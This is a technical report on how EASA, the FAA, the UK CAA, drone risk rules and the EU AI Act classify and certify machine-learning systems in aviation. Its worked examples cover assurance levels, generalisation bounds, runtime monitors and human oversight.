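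The FOR-DEC AI cockpit aid is a test case for the boundaries between the lower AI levels. According to AVweb, it was one of ten finalists chosen from fifty entries to the first EASA "AI Olympics" in September 2026. The name stands for the six steps of an established decision method: facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. Kairos Aeroespacial says in its undated brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, that the aid analyses operational data in real time and guides the crew through each step, for example when there is smoke in the cockpit.

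Gathering and analysing the facts is a Level 1A function. Identifying the available courses of action and evaluating their consequences supports a decision, so the whole aid is Level 1B under the rule that the highest level applies. Kairós's statement that the pilot remains the decision-maker fits 1B but would also be true of a Level 2A system that executes the pilot's choice. The level therefore depends on what the software does at the execution step, which the brochure describes as implementing the chosen plan. The brochure also advertises integration with air traffic control communication. The aid is 1B if the software only displays a checklist and a draft message, but 2A if it sends the message or loads a new route once the pilot has chosen an airport.

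### What the newer drafts change

The first rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, would move classification from guidance into formal specifications. EASA told the trade publication Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that the proposal classifies AI systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements. EASA also said that systems in certified environments may not keep learning during operation. This restriction supports the fixed AI level, because a model that kept learning in service could acquire behaviour that the original classification did not cover.

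The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of this approach. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-making authority, and it warned against rules that could be read as granting AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts. This position clearly excludes Level 2B, where the end user has only partial authority, but its effect on Level 2A is less clear. EASA considers the pilot to have full authority at Level 2A, yet an automatic landing system at that level may itself choose between landing and going around. If the association means "sole" literally, it could accept Level 2A systems that carry out a pilot's decision but reject those that make decisions themselves.

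The newer guidance adds a Level 0. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA calls it "non-decisional information automation", meaning AI that helps to acquire and analyse information but does not interact directly with an end user and is not linked to decision-making. No level in Issue 02 clearly fits such a system, because Level 1A assumes that the information helps a person, and Level 3B, the only level without an end user, is for systems that decide and act.

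An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), gives a fuller account of the opening chapters of the draft Issue 03, though applicants should check it against the draft before relying on it. According to the post, the boundary between Levels 0 and 1 depends only on whether an end user is in direct contact with the AI. EASA's own description for the Asia-Pacific authorities adds a second condition, that there is no link to a decision.

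The second condition makes a large difference for a climb-rate predictor inside a conflict tool. No controller interacts with the predictor, so a test based only on direct contact would put it at Level 0. Yet its output determines which aircraft the tool highlights, and controllers act on that. EASA's two-part description avoids this result, as does the rule against slicing, which makes the applicant classify the whole tool. Taken literally, however, the second condition would mean that almost nothing qualifies for Level 0, because people rarely analyse information that no decision will use. EASA probably means decisions during operation, and the final text would be clearer if it specified this.

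According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft Issue 03 proposes two kinds of oversight for Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only after an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring in place of a person. EASA reportedly intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. This is a bold reading for delegated oversight because the overseer is another machine, and the case for it would have to rest on the people who design and monitor the arrangement.

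The post also uses "human-AI teaming" only for Level 2B, whereas Issue 02 applies the term to both parts of Level 2. Applicants who use both documents should therefore cite the level as well as the name.

### Where two competent applicants could disagree

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents HaGen, a tool that uses incident reports to generate hazard scenarios for safety analysts. Its developers assign it to Level 1A, the lowest level, because the model makes no decisions and an expert reviews every scenario before it enters any document relevant to certification.

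Those reasons do not distinguish 1A from 1B, since a Level 1B system makes no decisions either. An analyst who accepts, changes or rejects a proposed scenario is doing much the same as a pilot who accepts or changes a suggested radio frequency. The developers could reasonably argue for 1A on the grounds that a scenario is information about what might go wrong, while the pilot will act on a frequency. But an applicant who followed the rule on doubt would choose 1B.

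Issue 02 is inconsistent about systems that act once a person approves, such as version 2 of the conflict tool. EASA says in the overview that the end user implements all actions at Level 1, and it places the automatic execution of a human decision at 2A when describing the boundaries. But in a note between the boundary descriptions, EASA adds that a Level 1 system may also carry out actions automatically, depending on the concept of operations, and that this is not relevant to the classification. An applicant could use the note to put version 2 at 1B. The case for 2A is stronger because the main text supports it in two places, but EASA should remove the note or explain which actions it covers.

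Version 3 is the hardest to place. It belongs at 2A on teaming, because it doesn't discuss strategy, share an awareness of the situation or renegotiate tasks. However, its authority may put it at 2B. The controller can cross-check every turn when traffic is light, which is the definition of "directed", but in a busy sector the tool in practice takes some decisions independently, which is closer to "supervised".

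The difficulty arises because EASA combines authority and communication in one step. It assumes that a system with more authority will also communicate better, but version 3 has the authority without the communication. The rule for doubtful cases puts the tool at 2B, where the applicant would face expectations about collaboration that the tool was not designed to meet. Changing the tool would improve safety more than disputing its level. The applicant could limit the number of aircraft the tool handles at once, so that the controller can check every turn and 2A becomes defensible, or it could add the missing communication functions.

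Another disagreement concerns a system that flies the aircraft while the pilot rests in the cockpit and wakes the pilot if needed. EASA's overview in Issue 02 describes Level 3A as remote monitoring, which doesn't fit a pilot on board. The detailed definitions describe a person whose authority is limited and depends on an alert, which does fit. They are the better guide, because a person's location doesn't determine how closely they supervise the aircraft. A pilot in the cockpit may be asleep, while a remote operator may watch a single drone continuously and be ready to correct every action.

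Applicants also have a reason to favour a lower level if it means less work, and the rule on doubt only helps when they admit doubt. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges. It suggests that authorities ask about the intended function, the operating limits and the human role before discussing the route to approval. For the cockpit aid, such a meeting could establish whether the software transmits anything itself. For version 3 of the conflict tool, the authority could ask how many turns the tool may send in a minute and how long a controller needs to check each one.

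## How AI level and severity of failure together set the evidence required

The amount of evidence EASA expects depends on both the AI level and the assurance level, which is the rigour of development that the severity of a failure requires. EASA notes in Issue 02 that even a Level 1A application may be safety-critical.

Two hypothetical cockpit systems show how far AI level and severity of failure can diverge. One is the Level 1A landing display described earlier, which uses a neural network to find the runway. If pilots use it to land in fog with no other guidance, a convincing but wrong position could lead them to fly into the ground. That failure would be catastrophic, so the component needs assurance level A.

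The other system is an assistant that plans cruise speeds with the pilot. They can reassign work between them during the flight, and the assistant may set speeds itself within limits enforced by conventional software. This makes it Level 2B, but its worst error would only waste fuel, so assurance level D is enough. EASA would currently refuse the landing display because of its assurance level but could accept the speed assistant.

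### What each input adds

Issue 02 contains about 130 objectives, which its proportionality chapter groups by AI level. Some apply to every system from 1A to 2B, some apply from 1B upward, some from 2A upward, and some only to 2B. For each assurance level, a matrix shows whether the applicant must meet an objective, must meet it with independent confirmation, or may choose whether to meet it.

| What the applicant provides | When EASA expects it |
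|---|---|
| A description and classification of the system, with safety, security and ethics assessments | Always |
| A numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the developers' own data | Higher assurance levels; at the applicant's discretion at level D |
| Independent confirmation of the result | Some objectives, at higher assurance levels |
| A system that builds its own representation of the situation | AI Levels 2A and 2B |
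| A system that shares situation awareness with the end user and can change the division of tasks | AI Level 2B only |
| An extra layer of protection, such as a monitor on the model's output | More likely as either level rises |

A higher AI level mostly adds objectives about how the system works with people, while a higher assurance level mostly requires closer examination of the model. If the designers of the speed assistant removed its ability to reassign tasks, it would drop to Level 2A and they would avoid the objectives on collaboration, but the evidence required about its model would stay much the same. The landing display has no authority that its designers could remove, so they can reduce their assurance work only by reducing the harm an error could do. For example, they might restrict the display to clear weather, when the pilot can see the runway.

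### Limits on criticality

For now, EASA accepts machine learning only in less critical components. It allows supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, at level C or D on an aircraft and at SWAL 3 or 4 in air traffic management. It allows unsupervised learning, in which the model looks for patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D or SWAL 4. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience with its guidance and because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet. It considers unsupervised learning even less mature, particularly the methods for predicting performance on new data.

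The amount of testing required is another reason for caution. The calculation that gave three billion failure-free hours for catastrophic failures gives about 30 million for hazardous failures and 300,000 for major ones.

EASA sets different limits for aircraft and air traffic systems. Level C and SWAL 2 have the same objectives because they share a column in EASA's matrix, yet EASA accepts components at level C but not at SWAL 2. The lack of experience and methods doesn't explain this difference.

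Engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower assurance level than the function it serves, because an independent component would catch its failure. EASA does not allow this for items inside an AI/ML constituent, its term for a model together with the ordinary hardware and software that prepare its inputs and process its outputs.

For the landing display, a conventional radio landing aid that cross-checks the network's position might allow the network to drop from level A to level C. The rule clearly bars a reduction for items inside the constituent, but it is less clear whether an independent system outside it may lower the level of the whole constituent. An applicant should settle this with EASA before designing the system, because the answer decides whether the project can go ahead.

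The first rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, keeps a limit of this kind. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially restricts the criticality of AI systems, but did not name the levels in its statement.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft Issue 03 would let applicants reduce the assurance level by one step if they can show that the system makes operations safer overall. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set minimum.

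A good argument for such a rule is that a conventional safety assessment counts the harm a system may do when it fails but not the accidents it prevents, so an authority could reject a system that would save lives. But the applicant has to estimate the benefit from the model's expected performance, and a lower assurance level means weaker evidence about that performance. The final text should also specify whether the reduction applies before the criticality limits. If it does, a level B system could be reduced to level C and become eligible.

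### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

EASA expects learned models to be developed rigorously, as it does conventional software. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, it also expects the applicant to derive a conservative failure probability from the model's test results. It acknowledges that connecting machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. The overall aim is for the AI-based system to pose no more risk than an equivalent conventional one.

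Version 1 of the conflict tool, which uses a learned model to predict climb and descent rates, illustrates the steps. All the numbers below are invented.

**Hazard and assurance level.** The air traffic service provider first identifies the hazard, which here is that the tool fails to highlight a conflict in time. The severity depends partly on how far the provider may count on the controller to notice the conflict anyway. Suppose the assessment leads to software assurance level (SWAL) 3 and a limit of one missed conflict per 1,000 hours in a sector, the block of airspace that a controller or small team handles. At SWAL 2, EASA's limits would rule out the learned model.

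The sector has two conflicts an hour, or 2,000 in 1,000 hours, so the tool may miss at most one in 2,000. The provider reserves half of this allowance for radar faults and other conventional causes. Model errors may therefore cause at most one miss in 4,000 conflicts, or 0.025%.

Next, the developers list the ways the model can fail and how they could detect each one. If the model returns no value, ordinary code can detect that at once. A plausible but wrong value is harder to detect, and it can hide a conflict. A predicted climb that is too slow can make the aircraft seem to stay safely below the other one, while one that is too fast can make it seem to be safely above by the time they cross.

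The developers measure the share of conflicts that the tool misses because of a wrong prediction. The average error in feet per minute would be a poor measure of safety, because a model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong on the few flights that matter. The developers test the tool on 100,000 conflicts built from flight records that they held back from training, and it misses 12, or 0.012%.

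**Performance on unseen data.** This result is below the limit of 0.025%, but the provider needs to know the miss rate in service, which nobody can measure in advance. EASA suggests estimating it from the error on the data that the developers have, plus an allowance called the generalisation gap:

$$E_{\text{out}} \leq E_{\text{in}} + \text{generalisation gap}$$

Here $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error on new data. In the example, the 0.012% from the held-back flights takes the place of $E_{\text{in}}$. The size of the allowance depends heavily on the statistical method. A standard general-purpose formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the following allowance for 100,000 test cases at 95% confidence:

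$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 100{,}000}} \approx 0.0039$$

That is 0.39%, about fifteen times the total error the provider can accept. Reducing it to the 0.013% that remains would take almost 90 million test conflicts. A method suited to rare events gives a much tighter bound. With 12 misses in 100,000, the true rate is at most about 0.019%, again with 95% confidence. EASA anticipates that the allowance may be too large, in which case the applicant can look for a stronger bound or change the system's design.

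A limit of 0.025% equals 25 misses in 100,000 conflicts, but a model that misses 25 in the test could easily do worse in service. With the tighter method, the provider can require the model to miss no more than 16, which leaves a safety margin of nine misses.

The developers then calculate the effect of the ordinary code that processes the model's output. That code might treat each aircraft as occupying a larger band of altitudes than predicted, which would prevent some misses but also highlight more pairs of aircraft that are in no danger.

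**Where the errors occur.** These calculations describe averages, but EASA tells applicants to look for the conditions in which errors are concentrated. Suppose 6 of the 12 misses occurred among the 2,000 conflicts involving aircraft with a new type of engine. The miss rate for that group would be 0.3%, twelve times the limit, even though the model passes the test overall. The developers could collect more records of such aircraft, or use conventional performance equations for them until the model improves.

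More records help here because the error comes from a lack of knowledge, which EASA calls epistemic uncertainty. Adding more flights would not remove random noise in wind measurements, which is an example of aleatory uncertainty. EASA expects developers to reduce such noise where practicable and to allow cautiously for the rest in the safety assessment.

The averages also hold only while traffic resembles the test data. Aircraft with the new engine account for 2% of the test conflicts. If airlines buy more of them and their share rises to 20%, the overall miss rate climbs to about 0.065%, more than twice the limit, even with the same model. EASA therefore wants applicants to decide before entry into service which data to record and which thresholds should prompt an investigation. In this example, the provider might investigate when the new engine's share passes 5%, while the expected miss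 rate is still below the limit at about 0.021%.

### Inputs outside the operational domain

The test results are evidence only for inputs like those tested. EASA defines one operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component, and expects the applicant to handle inputs outside either.

The system must first detect such inputs. For the climb-rate model this may be fairly simple, because each input, such as altitude or temperature, is a number with known limits. The system must also check combinations of inputs, because a heavy aircraft and a very hot day may each be within limits even if the records contain no heavy aircraft on very hot days. The landing display is much harder to protect, because no short list of limits can define an acceptable camera image. EASA suggests a separate detector that estimates whether an image resembles the training data,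 but it can also be wrong.

If an input is outside the model's domain but inside the whole system's, ordinary software may still be able to do the job, for example with the conventional climb equations. If the input is outside the whole system's domain, the tool cannot do its job, and EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe without it.

### Monitors and conventional backups

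Some applicants will be unable to meet every objective for explainability or for learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in data and training. EASA lets them address the remaining risk with an extra layer of protection called safety risk mitigation. The main example is a monitor that checks the model's output during operation, disables the model when the output looks wrong, and switches to a conventional backup.

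In the conflict tool, a monitor could check whether each predicted climb rate is within the aircraft type's achievable range and, if not, switch to the conventional equations. This would catch an absurd value but would accept a prediction of 1,500 feet per minute for an aircraft that will actually climb at 2,500. A stricter monitor could reject any prediction that differs much from the equations' result. But it would also reject correct predictions when the equations are wrong, and those cases are the reason for using a model.

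How much protection a backup adds also depends on how independent it is of the model. A monitor that catches 90% of the model's dangerous errors cuts the rate of undetected ones to a tenth of what it was. But a monitor that performs well on typical errors may fail on the rare ones that matter most. For example, two networks trained on the same flight records could both be wrong about the new engine. EASA warns applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated.

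*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more favourable case. ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance system, looks up its climb and descent instructions in precalculated data that is difficult to store on certified aircraft computers. Neural networks can compress the data, but they do not reproduce it exactly. A hybrid design called Safety Net reduces the storage needed while ensuring that the compressed data stays correct. Engineers can guarantee this because they already have the original data and can compare the compressed version with it. The conflict tool has no complete list of right answers, so its monitor can only check whether a prediction is reasonable.

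EASA also mentions letting the end user switch off the AI function so that wrong outputs do not distract them. This protection is weaker because the user must first realise that the outputs are wrong.

An extra layer of protection may make up only for gaps in explainability and learning assurance. An applicant cannot use it to excuse an incomplete safety assessment, weak information security, a missing ethics assessment or a poor description of how people will use the system. Designers need a complete safety assessment because they cannot build a good monitor until they know which outputs are dangerous. The monitor also needs a safety assessment, because it may fail to act or may disable a model that is working correctly.

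### Tools whose output someone checks

The 130 objectives concern systems in operation. For the AI tools that manufacturers, airlines and maintenance organisations use in their own work, EASA proposes that each aviation domain use a risk-based filter to decide which need qualification. The exemption for tools whose output someone verifies fully and independently is harder to meet than it sounds.

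Suppose a maintenance organisation uses an AI tool to look for cracks in photographs of engine blades. If an inspector examines every photograph and records a finding before seeing the tool's result, a crack the tool misses does no harm. If the inspector looks only at photographs the tool has marked, nobody checks the unmarked ones, so the tool needs qualification. An inspector who examines every photograph with the tool's marks already visible verifies the output fully but not independently, because the marks may draw attention away from other parts of the blade.

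Organisations often buy such a tool to save inspection time, but full independent verification leaves little time saved. The exemption fits best where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it.

### The unfinished industry standard and the state of certification

EASA's objectives describe what an applicant must show but often leave open how to show it. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are writing a joint standard for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. In November 2025, Werner and colleagues expected it to be first published in 2026. Before basing a project on it, an applicant should confirm that the standard is out and that EASA has accepted it.

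Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation had no certification process yet for AI-based systems because the existing standards were insufficient. EASA is somewhat more optimistic in Issue 02, where it considers the current certification specifications still valid for judging the safety of these systems, provided that new methods fill the gaps. It expects no changes to the EU certification rules for Levels 1A, 1B and 2A, and it can approve the first projects through special conditions. Level 2B will need new guidance and possibly changes to the specifications. The two views are compatible, since an authority can have rules that apply to a product without an agreed method for showing that the product meets them.

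EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific authorities mentions no certified AI-based system. It lists EASA's recent work as guidance, the rule proposal, research and a survey of professionals' views on ethics. A certified system in a critical role would have been an obvious example to include, but authorities may have approved systems that the paper doesn't mention, particularly ones with little effect on safety.

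Andrew Mitchell, head of training at flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or Level 3A system before 2035, and expects the first Level 3B approvals in 2050. He advised flight schools to concentrate on Level 1 for now. If those dates hold, the first approvals will be for systems that leave every decision to the end user, and the criticality limits will keep even these out of functions where failure would do the most harm.

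## How other authorities link the human role to risk

EASA's AI levels and criticality limits bind only applicants who need EASA's approval. A manufacturer that also sells in the United States or the United Kingdom must also satisfy those countries' authorities, and drone operators follow a separate risk assessment. These schemes differ in what the authority classifies, what it expects the human to do and what determines the risk.

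### The FAA's split between learned and learning AI

The main US document, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024, classifies AI by whether the software still changes in service, not on a scale of levels. Developers train "learned" AI beforehand and then freeze it, so the FAA can assess it as part of the design, like any other software. "Learning" AI keeps adapting during operation, and nobody can assess each version, so the safety case would have to cover the learning itself.

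A cockpit tool that recommends cruising altitudes is learned AI if the manufacturer retrains it every three months and installs the result, which makes four versions a year to assess. It is learning AI if it adjusts itself after every flight, and two aircraft that left the factory identical could soon give their pilots different advice. The FAA suggests that learning AI may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification. The agency gave learning AI a low priority and expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

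This split reflects how hard the evidence is to obtain and is unrelated to the system's authority, since a frozen model could fly an aircraft alone while one that keeps learning might only sort messages. The FAA sets the risk using the ordinary safety assessment and assurance levels, together with what it calls the safety continuum, the idea that society expects more safety from a scheduled airline flight than from an experimental flight or a small drone. For small drones, the FAA considers that level D may be enough even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, loss of control would normally be catastrophic and call for level A.

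The FAA's expectations of the human come mostly from rules that predate AI. It wants engineers to treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors problems unless AI adds a new risk. For large aeroplanes, US rule 25.1302 requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. EASA has a matching rule with the same number and also sets objectives for each AI level.

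### Tool or teammate

One of the FAA's principles is to avoid personifying AI by treating it as an algorithm or a computer, never as a human. According to the FAA, AI can perform autopilot functions and control parts of a flight, but it cannot be a co-pilot or take part in crew resource management, the practice by which crew members share information and question one another's decisions. The FAA also avoids writing about "trust" in AI.

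It gives two reasons. The first is that calling software a colleague suggests it could carry responsibility, when responsibility for an automated task moves from the operator to the designer. The second is that people expect a colleague to fail as a human does. An overloaded co-pilot slows down, hesitates or asks for help, but a neural network may answer as quickly as ever when it meets conditions missing from its training data.

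EASA's vocabulary is very different from the FAA's. In June 2026, EASA was still describing Level 2 as "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", and its main example of collaboration is a virtual co-pilot. Much of the disagreement is about wording. For example, if a pilot asks a system to take over speed control, an engineer can describe this to EASA as a new division of tasks and to the FAA as a change of mode.

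The difference is greater at Level 2B because EASA's virtual co-pilot discusses changes of plan with the pilot. The FAA holds that safety depends on pilots understanding that they cannot reason or negotiate with the system. The conversation that helps an applicant meet EASA's objectives could therefore count against the design with the FAA. A manufacturer might keep the function but give it a fixed set of commands, no name or personality, and a display that lists the tasks currently assigned to the system.

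The FAA is right to warn about unfamiliar failures, but changing the vocabulary will not solve the problem, because pilots may well treat a system that talks and takes over tasks as a colleague, whatever the manual calls it.

EASA and the FAA also place responsibility differently. EASA regards the end user as accountable for the operation at Levels 1 and 2. Under the FAA's principle, some responsibility has already shifted to the designer when a Level 2A system flies part of an approach.

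### The first agreed method in the United States

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general guidance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes an early case, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Because the function only advises and the pilot decides, Collins could develop it at level D.

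Collins first gave the FAA a paper on the network's design, operational domain, training data and test results. They then agreed on how Collins could show compliance and recorded the method in an issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle unusual questions in a project. The agreement is narrower than a general certification process for AI, but it shows that an authority and an applicant can agree on a method for a learned component. Cofer works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant.

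It was also a favourable case because the older algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any test input, as the original tables can for the compressed version of ACAS X. A network that finds runways in camera images has no such source of correct answers.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has told industry that it wants requirements and evidence on six characteristics of the finished model. For the altitude tool, they might mean the following:

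- **Precision:** how closely the recommendations match the correct ones in the data used to build the model.
- **Behaviour:** what the tool recommends inside its operational domain, and what it does outside it.
- **Expected error:** how far wrong its recommendations are likely to be on future flights.
- **Confidence:** how sure the developers can be of that estimate, as a statistical figure.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes with a small change in input. A recommendation that jumps by 4,000 feet when the temperature rises by one degree would need an explanation.
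- **Completeness of data:** whether the data cover the full range of valid weights, temperatures and winds.

The FAA is also working with NASA on a broader way to argue that a system is safe. The applicant would show that the specified behaviour is what users need, that the system performs it correctly, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers the last requirement the largest challenge for AI, because a learned model may behave in unintended ways that testing has not revealed.

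The FAA has been slow to issue general guidance. Its roadmap scheduled a draft policy statement and a draft policy memo for the end of 2024, and position papers on particular uses for early 2026. The FAA's *Q4 2025 Small Airplane Issues List* (2025) still gives little guidance on AI software beyond stating that the FAA must be involved and that applicants should contact it. In a separate entry on autopilots that adapt in flight, the FAA calls them non-deterministic and says it is still drafting policy for them. In 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, although the FAA may have been working on some internally. A US applicant therefore has to negotiate much of the evidence with the FAA for each project.

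### The United Kingdom: trust and the human role

The UK is no longer part of EASA, and its own regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), is at an earlier stage. In its *Strategy for Regulating AI and Advanced Automation in Aerospace* (2024), the CAA separates "frozen" models from those that learn online, much as the FAA does, and considers the industry's preference for frozen models reasonable. It is unlikely to certify a model by itself, and would instead assess the software system that contains the model and the function it is meant to perform.

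The CAA describes automation in terms of the tasks that technology takes over. Flying passengers to another airport includes starting the engines, taxiing, taking off and landing, and automating any of these tasks changes what people have to control and monitor. In the CAA's example, a flight engineer in a 1960s airliner monitored and controlled the fuel throughout the flight, whereas a modern system does nearly all of this and the pilot may only monitor consumption.

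The CAA then separates automation from autonomy. Even a fully automated system is autonomous only when people trust it enough to stop supervising it. By this definition, version 3 of the conflict tool becomes autonomous once the controller stops checking its turns. The CAA acknowledges the risk of automation bias, where people trust a system that does not deserve it. It also says that the methods for establishing trust, such as testing and explainability, are not yet mature for most uses of AI in aerospace.

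The CAA's strategy has no equivalent of EASA's matrix of objectives, but the CAA expects human factors to become central to AI regulation. It intends to study loss of skill, situation awareness and trust. It also applies five government principles to AI, including a person's ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. The strategy's scope is wider than that of the FAA's roadmap because the CAA also protects consumers.

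The law on responsibility is also under review. The CAA and the Department for Transport asked the Law Commission of England and Wales to examine the rules for autonomous flight, covering drones, electric aircraft that take off vertically, and the air traffic systems that would support them. Historically, liability has rested mainly on people such as pilots and controllers.

For 2026/27, the CAA plans to map how the industry uses AI and find gaps and overlaps in the rules, so that it can develop proportionate guidance. In its strategy, the CAA expects mandates for new rules between 2026 and 2028. For now, UK applicants have principles and ordinary aviation law, but few AI-specific thresholds.

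### Drones: from ground and air risk to an assurance level

Drone regulators assess risk more directly, by considering who might be hit. JARUS, the group of aviation authorities whose automation levels appeared earlier, wrote the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for flights too risky for the simplest rules but not requiring full aircraft certification. JARUS published version 2.5 in 2024. EASA adopted it in 2025, and the CAA uses a British adaptation.

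One example is a drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second. It inspects power lines beyond the pilot's sight, below 500 feet, in uncontrolled rural airspace. Up to 200 people per square kilometre live along the route.

SORA bases ground risk on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. This drone falls in the column of its table for up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second, and the route falls in the row for fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, which gives ground risk class 5.

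Low drone flights in uncontrolled rural airspace fall in air risk class b. The classes run from a, where the drone should almost never meet another aircraft, to d, the highest risk.

A table combines the ground and air risk classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. For example, ground class 5 with air class b gives SAIL IV.

The arithmetic behind the table is roughly logarithmic. JARUS aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours, and each higher SAIL corresponds to a rate of lost control ten times lower. SAIL IV stands for about one loss in 10,000 hours. If a crash endangers 50 square metres, an illustrative figure, the expected number of people in that area is 0.01, so the risk per flight hour is:

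$$\frac{200}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 50 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

If the operator adds a parachute that reliably softens the impact, the ground risk falls by one class and the operation drops to SAIL III. This matters in the EU because EASA generally has to verify the drone's design at SAIL IV. If the same flight moves into controlled airspace, the air risk rises to class c and the operation returns to SAIL IV even with the parachute.

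The SAIL determines how strongly the operator must support each of 17 safety objectives. Several concern the crew:

| Objective | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| Training, crew coordination and fitness to fly | Medium | Medium |
| Automatic protection against pilot inputs that exceed the drone's limits | Low | Medium |
| Safe recovery from human error | Low | Medium |
| Evaluation of the pilot's displays and controls | Low: inspection or analysis is enough | Medium: demonstration or simulation |

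The air risk adds a separate requirement to avoid other aircraft. For air risk class b, the guidance expects the operator to detect about half of the aircraft that come near and to get an avoidance command to the drone within five seconds, not counting the pilot's reaction time.

SORA has a clear advantage over a scale of levels because anyone can trace a requirement back to a population figure and a type of airspace. But the automation level is not an input to the SAIL, so the same table applies whether the pilot steers the drone or only supervises it. The parachute also lowers the standard for evaluating the displays, although it does not make the pilot's job any easier. This is consistent if the only concern is harm to people on the ground, but it gives no assurance that the pilot can oversee the drone. JARUS covers automation in its separate methodology, which an authority has to apply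 alongside SORA.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers nearly every sector and sorts AI mainly by use. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to a single high-risk category. This category includes any AI system that is a product covered by listed EU product laws, or a safety component of such a product, if an independent body must assess the product.

Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person responsible must be able to:

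- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context, so they can vary within the high-risk category, but the category has no grades. A component whose wrong output could kill everyone on board and one whose wrong output could injure only a few people may both be high-risk, whereas EASA would give them different assurance levels. An assistant whose errors could only waste fuel would probably fall outside the category.

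Aircraft manufacturers do not apply Article 14 directly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I. EASA's founding regulation is listed there, in an entry that refers to drones. Article 108 amends that regulation so that future rules on airworthiness and air traffic services, as well as drones, must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they deal with AI safety components. EASA's first proposal for rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, follows from this duty.

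Aviation rules can specify what should take the place of a stop button in an aircraft, which a law for all sectors cannot do. An aircraft on final approach cannot simply stop, as software that screens job applications can. The equivalent might be a return to manual control or an automatic climb away from the runway, and the safer choice depends on height, weather and whether the pilot is ready.

An airline's AI system can still be high-risk under a different part of the Act if it monitors employees' performance or assigns work based on their behaviour. Article 14 then applies directly.

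The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that it took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products. They had been due in August 2026 and August 2027 respectively. In aviation, the delay mainly gives the rule-makers more time, because manufacturers were already waiting for EASA's rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA worried whether the joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, would be ready in time to support the rules the Act requires.

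### Approval in two jurisdictions

| Subject | Agreement | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Models that keep learning | EASA, the FAA and the CAA all start with models frozen before use | The FAA leaves open repeated certification of learning systems; EASA's proposal excludes learning in operation |
| What sets the risk | Greater possible harm calls for stronger evidence | EASA adds the AI level; the FAA considers the kind of flight; SORA counts people and air traffic; the AI Act has one high-risk category |
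| The human role | People must understand the system and be able to intervene | EASA describes some systems as collaborators; the FAA rejects this; SORA's SAIL ignores how much is automated |
| Responsibility | People and organisations answer for the system | EASA stresses the end user at Levels 1 and 2; the FAA stresses the designer as tasks move to the machine; UK law is under review |
| Evidence about the model | Conventional software methods are not enough | EASA examines the learning process closely; the FAA concentrates on the finished model |

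A manufacturer that wants both EASA and the FAA to approve an altitude tool like the one from Collins can do some of the work once. Both authorities use the same methods to assess system safety and the same standard for ordinary software, DO-178C, which Europe publishes as ED-12C. The manufacturer can also use the same operational domain, training records and test flights for both.

It would have to do the following twice:

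- **Classification.** For EASA, the manufacturer has to justify an AI level, probably 1B because the tool suggests a choice. The FAA has no such level and would start from the function and its assurance level.
- **Evidence about learning.** EASA expects the manufacturer to show how it chose and checked the data and controlled the training, and that the installed model behaves like the trained one. The FAA expects requirements and measurements for its six characteristics. A limit on performance with new data is optional under EASA's guidance at level D, but the FAA would still want figures for expected error and confidence.
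- **The case for the human role.** EASA has specific objectives for explaining the tool's output to pilots. The FAA would assess the same display under its existing human-factors rules.
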